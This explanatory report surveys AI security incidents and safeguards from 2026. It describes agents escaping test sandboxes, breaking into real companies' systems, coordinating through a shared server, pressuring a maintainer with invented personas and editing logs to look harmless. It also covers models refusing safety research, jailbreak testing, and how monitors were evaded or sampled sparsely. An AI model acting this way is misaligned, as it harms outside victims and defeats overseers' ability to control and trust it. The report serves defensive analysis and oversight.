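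Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK institute got answers to single questions within hours, but had not extracted complete long attacks by the time of release. The institute warned against using its testing time to compare Fable 5 with other models. Mowshowitz concluded from the August risk report that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American government testers have also examined several versions of Anthropic's safeguards.

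Anthropic's October 2026 results on the biological classifiers showed that its own attackers had improved since then. The automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, but these were not independent trials because they reused the same eight questions. The comparisons also rank attackers against each other and don't measure how much dangerous help the winning attacks obtained. Even so, the system's speed suggests that people may find few successful attacks in a bug bounty only because they run out of time or patience, and that the June results for hacking should inspire less confidence than they did.

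The classifiers can also block legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but harmless questions through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. These figures cover 16 policy areas, from child safety to elections, so they are a poor measure of how often security researchers are blocked. A researcher's request that goes to Opus 4.8 may also be answered, and so not counted as refused, even though Opus 4.8 is a weaker model. ALICE, another outside tester, found that the safeguards treated borderline security requests inconsistently. Anthropic deliberately blocks some work that could serve either defence or attack, and directs researchers who do such work to Opus 4.8 through a separate verification programme.

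### Privacy and long campaigns

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want an AI company to delete their conversations immediately, an arrangement called zero data retention. This protects them if the company suffers a breach or an employee tries to read their conversations. But it also removes the records the company needs to recognise a misuse campaign made up of requests that each look innocent.

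Suppose that the odds of an account belonging to an attacker start at 1 to 100,000, and each request it sends is 1.1 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest customer. If the requests are independent, the odds after n of them are

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 1.1ⁿ.

A single request barely changes the odds that an account belongs to an attacker, but after 150 requests the odds are about 16 to 1 that it does. Real requests are related to each other, so it would take more of them to reach those odds, and a developer that keeps no record of requests can't combine the evidence from them.

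In 2026 Anthropic began moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. One reason, according to the blog post on its August risk report, is that hacking campaigns and attempts to develop biological weapons may be recognisable only across many requests. The other is that keeping the data can protect customers when somebody uses a stolen account or key to attack the company that owns it. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by comparing requests over time.

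An attacker can avoid detection under a 30-day retention limit by spreading requests over several months. If the 150 requests in the example came at a steady rate over five months, the developer would have only 30 of them at any time, and the odds would still be about 5,700 to 1 against an attack. With a longer limit, the developer would catch more campaigns, but more private data would be at risk. The blogger expects some heavily regulated customers to leave Anthropic over the 30-day rule.

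In September 2026 Anthropic offered a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). In principle, software could raise an alarm as requests arrive and keep only a suspicion score, so that no employee reads ordinary conversations. But once conversations are deleted, investigators can't search them for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack or check whether an old alarm was mistaken. Customers with sensitive data may accept that tradeoff, but it makes the quality of the automated monitor much more important.

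### The missing biological classifiers

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that outside contractors had used its models for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The contractors rate answers and hold conversations to help improve the models. About 50,000 of them generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

The problem arose because the contractors' traffic mistakenly carried a software flag, meant for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off the blocking. Blocking and logging should have backed each other up, but the flag also turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so none reached reviewers.

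Account checks provided little protection. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even a beginner seeking a weapon. It thinks that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them as a red-teamer, trying to provoke dangerous answers.

Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its first risk report in February, and the report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Neither The Next Web nor the security blogger explains how the company found the gap.

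To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from official red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but nothing clearly concerning.

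The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about a spy among the red-teamers. If one of those 378 conversations was malicious, a random sample of 30 had a 92% chance of missing it. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon takes repeated use over weeks, and most of the conversations were short. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so some had plenty of opportunity for repeated use.

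The company could do this review only because it had kept the conversations. If it had kept them for only 30 days, it could have reviewed only about the last month of the eleven-month gap. It now rates the catastrophic risk from its models in February as "low" instead of "very low", and thinks it more likely that there are other undiscovered failures of this kind. Mowshowitz agrees that this possibility is the main reason to worry.

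### The key that reached Mythos Preview

In the second failure, a few contractors at data-labelling companies deliberately exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, then used models unrelated to their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. The model was running without the biological classifiers that block dangerous answers.

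Anthropic learned of the theft from an outside tip in April 2026, confirmed it, and contained it within 90 minutes. But the route had been open for several weeks, and the company's own monitoring had not triggered an alert. The access ran through the vendor's environment, not the service ordinary customers use.

Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core network. Mowshowitz notes that the company also reviewed the logs, and agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons. He worries more that they might have collected answers to train another model.

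Neither incident required a clever jailbreak. The classifiers were not running on the route the contractors used, and red-teaming the public service would not have revealed this. A developer could look for similar gaps by testing every route, including each supplier's, with a harmless message that should trigger the classifiers, and checking that it is blocked and logged.

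## Keeping a model inside the systems it is allowed to use

Account checks and classifiers limit what people can get from a model. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools and little supervision, its developer also has to limit what the model can reach. These technical limits on the networks, credentials and tools available to a running model are called containment.

Suppose a developer lets its agents install software from an internal server that can reach the internet, and all the agents share one credential for it. A weak model would just install its software, but a model that is good at finding flaws and is stuck on its task may discover that the server can connect it to other places too. On the open internet, it can find passwords that people have published by accident and use them to enter other systems. Nobody chose to give the agent this access, and perhaps nobody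 is watching. An ordinary security failure has then become a loss of control, in which people no longer direct what the system does and may not be able to stop it in time.

### Overstepping, self-copying and sabotage

A model acts outside its bounds when it uses systems or permissions that its operator did not intend it to use. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to someone else's machines, is more serious because the model could keep running after its developer shut it down. A model could also sabotage its developer, for instance by hiding a flaw in safety research or in the code that trains its successor.

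Models have acted outside their bounds in real systems many times, but there is no confirmed case of a frontier model copying its own weights out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) found no attempt to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. That is uncomfortably close, but OpenAI does not list weights among what the agents took. A model trying to copy itself would also have to get about a terabyte of data past any limit on outbound transfers and find enough accelerators to run on.

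The evidence on deliberate sabotage comes from tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although some of the models often refused to help with such research. The four included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about the more capable models of mid-2026. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, but the crash was a side effect of heavy use, and nothing suggests they were trying to harm the company.

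### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off the filters that restrict such work in its products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes and were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

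The agents got past the boundary and onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in a shared server that supplied software packages. They also used the server as a message board to communicate with one another. OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI says that its own customers' data and services were unaffected. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

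The agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but had read that the public version of the test also checked how the solver reached it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

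OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents messaging each other and using forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. After the July crash, the company repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A security alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered the break-in. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier without knowing who was responsible.

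OpenAI has since quarantined the research model's weights, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and delayed training. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have ended the June test, if the alert counted as severe enough.

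### One testing company's mistake

Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, the security company that had earlier written with Anthropic about confidential computing. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

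Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped once it concluded the target was real.

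Anthropic discovered these incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's announcement. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found that incident in August. A much wider search, starting from 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

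Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside parties, and paused its own tests for a shorter time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Meta has published much less. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 was also doing a capture-the-flag exercise at Irregular. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Cyber Daily reports that the model then made several changes inside the victim's systems. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular told Meta about the incident, and that Meta has not named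 the victim or said whether any data was exposed. On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a timeline, an explanation of who or what was monitoring the test, and a list of the changes it was making. Meta had not made any of these public by then.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, an outside testing company, and stopped each time after determining that the company was real. According to Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. OpenAI has also reported an incident in Irregular's tests. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, but when four developers hire the same company, one mistake can affect all four.

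### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing a new simulated network with an older one to improve its measurements of hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. No agent escaped from its sandbox, but neither the network nor the instructions limited what the agents could do online.

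AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

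The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute now requires a justification for internet access and is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

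### What security and safety can each repair

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's models were connected by accident, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. He said all the cases involved a lack of monitoring.

All of those are security failures. So is switching off a model's filters without replacing them with another safeguard. Testers have a good reason to switch them off, but Anthropic acknowledges that doing so is safe only if the containment works. A model's readiness to go on attacking a real company is a safety failure, since a human tester who accidentally reached a stranger's server would be expected to stop even if nothing blocked them from continuing.

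The chance that a test run harms an outsider is roughly

chance that the boundary fails × chance that the model carries on × chance that nobody stops it in time.

Suppose the boundary fails in 1 run in 1,000 and monitoring misses half of what follows. Over 10,000 runs, a model that carries on after a failure 80% of the time would cause about four harmful incidents, and one that carries on 30% of the time would cause 1.5. If better monitoring missed only 1 case in 20, the first model would cause 0.4.

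In a simulation where Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Better training seems to help, but not enough for a developer to rely on it. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by luck, because when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack.

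Anthropic and OpenAI tested defences against their past incidents when they already knew what to look for, which makes those defences look stronger. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if Irregular's tests had been sealed off as intended, and that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

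The three terms in the formula also affect one another, because a model that is both capable and reckless can weaken the measures meant to compensate for its recklessness. OpenAI's agents created a gap in the boundary themselves. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

A developer can't cut every agent off from the internet, because some need it to do their jobs. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki, apparently while doing web research tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists another OpenAI agent that reportedly got unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June while researching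 spending on medicines. When agents have internet access, the developer depends more on live monitoring and the model's own restraint.

Safety teams can make models better at staying within the systems they are allowed to use by fixing flawed training tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including some that were broken or rewarded cheating. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

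### Ordinary containment measures

Most containment measures are familiar from conventional security, such as closing the network by default and opening only the connections a task needs. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run unreleased models without internet access, except for a connection to the model itself, and to keep the credentials for that connection outside the sandbox. Shared services need particular care. OpenAI's sandboxes were separate from one another, but the agents in them coordinated through a software server they all used. A cap on outgoing data would not have prevented this, because the messages were tiny.

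Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's agents had a shared credential that let them write to the software server as well as download from it, so they built their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Read-only access would probably have prevented that, but not the messages they later found a way to leave without a credential.

Agents, like staff, should have short-lived credentials. A developer can issue a separate credential for each run and cancel it when the run ends, so it won't work if an agent passes it to another agent the next day. Investigators can also use separate credentials to identify which run was responsible for an incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work after the July crash.

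Testers also need to verify the set-up, because Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly thought their tests were sealed. Anthropic asks its partners to check the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment.

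The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access but does, it has a reason to treat any real website it finds as part of the simulation. Telling it not to access the internet is a clear instruction whether or not it has access.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop a run and know when to do so. Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) recommends live monitoring, logs, alerts and a means of halting agents. Automatic shutdown matters because agents run overnight and can try many routes at once. But OpenAI could have stopped its test in June. Its staff had the alert and had found the cause, and they judged that the test could continue.

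These measures have to continue after a model passes its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only once Anthropic's staff were using it. It recommends that developers rely less on testing before release and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

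### Dangerous goals or a narrow task?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told its models that they were in a simulation and asked them to break into something, and they did. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally. On this reading, the models had no aim beyond the exercise, and the testers' main mistake was to put them in a badly built environment.

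Anthropic has since changed its mind about part of this. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It still found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents.

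The other cases fit the narrow reading less well. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group. Credentials are useful for almost any purpose, so this is closer to the power-seeking that safety researchers worry about. But the group had formed to find test answers, and at least one agent took no part, writing that the attack was "clearly unethical."

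Willison, a programmer who has catalogued these incidents, suggested early on that OpenAI's main model lacked restraint because it was still in training and had not yet had the safety training that developers add later. This may be partly right, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same attack, and Anthropic's models had already had their safety training. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. This seems unlikely in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own models.

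The evidence is mixed on whether fixing the environment, by setting clear limits and making tasks solvable, is enough to stop the behaviour. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. AISI found that a faulty prompt had made some of its tasks look impossible by legitimate means, which probably encouraged the agents to overstep. But they also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In a separate analysis of hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. It concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

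An experiment by Anthropic suggests how a model trained to do well on narrow tasks could start to misbehave more broadly. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that could be passed by cheating. The training rewarded high scores and did not teach the model to resist oversight. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It had not behaved as badly before this training.

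## Judging whether the protections work, and responding when they fail

Regulators, customers and the developer's board members rarely get to inspect the systems that hold a model's weights, so they have to rely on what the company tells them, what auditors certify and what outsiders find out. None of this evidence can prove that an attempted theft would fail, but some of it is much stronger than the rest.

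### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists kinds of evidence about whether an attacker could steal the weights, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own statement | Which attackers the company aims to stop, and which it admits it can't | Whether the controls work as described |
| Certificate | That an auditor checked certain systems against a general standard | Whether those systems would stop someone who wants the weights |
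| Outside assessment without access | Broken promises, past incidents and gaps in published plans | Defences and faults the company keeps private |
| Audit with access | Whether each control exists, covers every copy and is switched on | How the controls hold up against an inventive attacker |
| Live attack exercise | A route that really works | That no other route exists |

A company's statements about its own security are mostly evidence of effort. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it used more than 100 security controls, but the number means little, because an intruder needs only one route the controls don't cover. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how spies work, but customers can't tell from such hires whether an old copy of the weights is still on a forgotten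 server. A company's admissions about what it can't stop deserve more trust, since it has little to gain by making them.

Software companies often offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. These auditors get inside access, but they check only the systems in the agreed scope, so a customer should ask whether it includes research clusters and rented machines. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies how well model weights must be protected against a foreign intelligence service.

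Outsiders without access can compare a company's promises with the public facts, as the essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* did. A US congressman's office did the same with Anthropic's answers about its models' attacks on real companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). It pointed out that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that the answers gave no indication that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

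An auditor with access can find a control that is documented but switched off, such as the biological classifiers that did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. In early 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given American and British government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. The researchers were testing resistance to misuse, so their results provide little evidence of how well either company guards its weights.

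When an attack exercise succeeds, nobody can dispute that the route works. In September 2026 Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported one such success, which came from a bug-hunting programme. Failed exercises prove much less. Suppose a company hires attackers once a year and they fail to reach the weights five years in a row. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, the chance of five failures would still be

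0.55⁵ ≈ 5%,

so a run like this barely rules out a system that falls to almost every second attempt. Hired attackers also don't bribe employees, threaten families or spend two years getting a spy a job.

An outside judge can learn a lot by asking how the company discovered its past failures. Anthropic learned of the contractors' stolen key from a tip, and Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had noticed it. In another case, described in the blog post, an Anthropic employee gave an agent a loosely defined task on a highly sensitive group of machines. The company didn't monitor this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to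 confirm this.

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so staff would not notice a theft in the same way. They would depend on monitoring, which can be thin. Anthropic's automated monitor checked only 0.2% of the type of internal traffic in which its models' hacking incidents occurred. If an attack took 100 steps and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance that it would check even one of them is

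1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

This monitor looks for misbehaving models, and Anthropic has other systems that watch for intruders. Anyone judging those systems should ask for the same figure.

### The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level of RAND's scale meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to each company as a whole. It therefore doesn't show whether the newest models are better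 protected than the older ones.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers far too little against a state such as China. She also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

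Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because SL3 depends on details that outsiders mostly can't see, such as who can approve access to the weights and whether an intruder has to defeat two independent defences. RAND might have missed good defences or serious faults, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 deserves little weight.

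The objection does little to show that Anthropic could stop a determined state. In its August risk report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown flaws, outside the scope of its protections, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Excluding sophisticated insiders also makes "just below SL3" more plausible, because RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminals.

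There is less evidence on OpenAI. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters and does not seem to have given a detailed reply since. Its rating is therefore based on what the two unnamed people said and Rosen's judgement. Anthropic's statement about other developers adds little, because Anthropic can't inspect a rival's network.

Evidence on other companies is mostly general. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, while *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 to SL3. The Washington Times (2024) reported harsher criticism from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. Interviews can uncover problems that public documents leave out, but unhappy employees may be more willing to talk, and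 these interviews are now more than two years old. Nobody seems to have published a separate rating on RAND's scale for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and the lack of ratings is no reason to think these companies are safer than the two in the report.

Any rating also goes out of date. According to the blog post, Anthropic's August report gives three reasons why guarding weights is getting harder. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies in quality. AI models are strengthening attackers faster than defences are improving. And as developers block legitimate-looking ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

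RAND's scale also leaves out secrets other than the weights. On 2 December, two days before the report, the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A spy might need only a few documents to steal those discoveries, and a company could lose them even if its weights had excellent protection.

### Weaknesses that a company can't publish

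Developers can publish much about their defences without helping attackers. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key. But describing an unfixed fault helps attackers exploit it.

Anthropic's August report says that its internal monitoring has some simple weaknesses, including ways to turn it off, but describes them only in the unredacted version. The company wanted to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data, since a model that had read about a weakness might exploit it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic asked several of its models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, and none mentioned the redacted ones. This supports the decision to redact them, although a model might still find them by experimenting.

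Redactions make the rest of a report harder to judge. The public table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". In August, the company withheld caveats on six of its controls for weights, so readers can't tell whether those caveats concern one laptop or half the data centres. Companies may also redact for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) withheld some text because it could increase misuse and some because it was commercially sensitive. The company decided for itself whether the public benefit of publishing justified the commercial cost.

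Confidential review is the most practical way around this. A reviewer reads the full text in confidence and then publishes an opinion. For the 2025 pilot, METR and an internal team at Anthropic saw everything the company had redacted, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version and on an unpublished document that included Anthropic's internal review and some monitoring results. That review concerned automated research, and someone reviewing the security of model weights would also need to see network plans and settings, and ideally have permission to attack the systems.

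Anthropic has also tried the cheaper option of having Claude review the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. The review is included in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web reports that Claude read about an incident that the public version leaves out. Claude can read every page quickly, but it is the company's own product and part of what the report assesses.

The reviewer's independence matters as much as the access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an external review of the risk reports but did not demand one for the August report. Mowshowitz, who was broadly pleased with how much Anthropic disclosed, thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time. His favourable view of the report also depends on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which only somebody with access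 can check.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments make confidential review compulsory. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the unredacted risk report and could publish disagreements with it, including objections to the redactions. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Evaluators would also have to protect what they learn, because a firm holding several developers' secrets would be an obvious target for spies.

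A reviewer could publish much about a test without helping attackers, including its date, the systems it covered, the type of attacker it imitated, and how many serious faults remained unfixed. The reviewer could publish the details of each fault once the company had fixed it.

### What the law requires

The main American laws on frontier developers require them to describe their security, keep their promises and report certain incidents. No state or federal law requires them to reach a particular level on RAND's scale.

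| Law | Protection of weights | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish an account of security practices and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
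| EU's AI Act and its code of practice | "Adequate" cybersecurity under the Act; a stated security goal under the code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal law | No general standard for model weights | None specific to AI models | None specific to weight security |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must explain how they protect unreleased weights from being changed or transferred by insiders or outsiders. The law holds each company to its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises SL4 but achieves only SL3 may violate the law, while one that promises little and does it complies.

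California's reporting rule has a bigger gap, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a model and quietly used it for research, the developer might never have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. SB 53 also lets a company redact text to protect trade secrets and security, but the company must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years so that an investigator can ask for it later.

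The European code covers theft better, because companies that sign it must report a serious breach involving the exfiltration of weights even if nobody gets hurt. They also name the attackers they aim to stop, who must include insiders and outsiders without state backing but don't have to include every state. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which makes sense because stealing such a model would give a thief little. The code is voluntary, but the Act's duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure is binding, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

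For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, whereas the European maximum is $300 million. The Californian fine alone would hardly persuade such a company to rebuild its data centres, although a lawsuit by the state's attorney general might embarrass it.

Federal law against trade-secret theft punishes the thief, as in the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, but doesn't set a standard for the developer's security. Government testing of the kind CyberScoop described happens by agreement with the companies. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, publicly traded companies generally have to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This protects shareholders, but the disclosure may contain very little about a model's dangers.

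The rules Anthropic proposed in June would close some of these gaps. Developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anybody was hurt. They would also have to test their defences regularly, tell a government agency what categories of problem they had found, and give it detailed documents on request. Fines would rise with global revenue. But the proposed penalties cover only false statements and failures to evaluate models, publish a framework or report incidents, so a company that honestly reported its security faults but didn't fix them might escape a fine.

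Employees can tell a regulator things that aren't in any published framework. Anthropic's proposals would protect employees and contractors who report problems, and its own policy prohibits retaliation for reports that the company has broken its scaling policy.

### Responding to a suspected theft

Suppose an alarm shows that a server running a model has been sending data to an unknown address at 1 gigabit per second for 40 minutes. It has sent 300 gigabytes, and the model's weights take up a terabyte. If the data contains the weights, the transfer will finish in about another hour and a half.

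The security team should stop the transfer before it knows what the data are. Blocking the connection makes sense whenever

chance that the theft is real × harm it would do > cost of the interruption.

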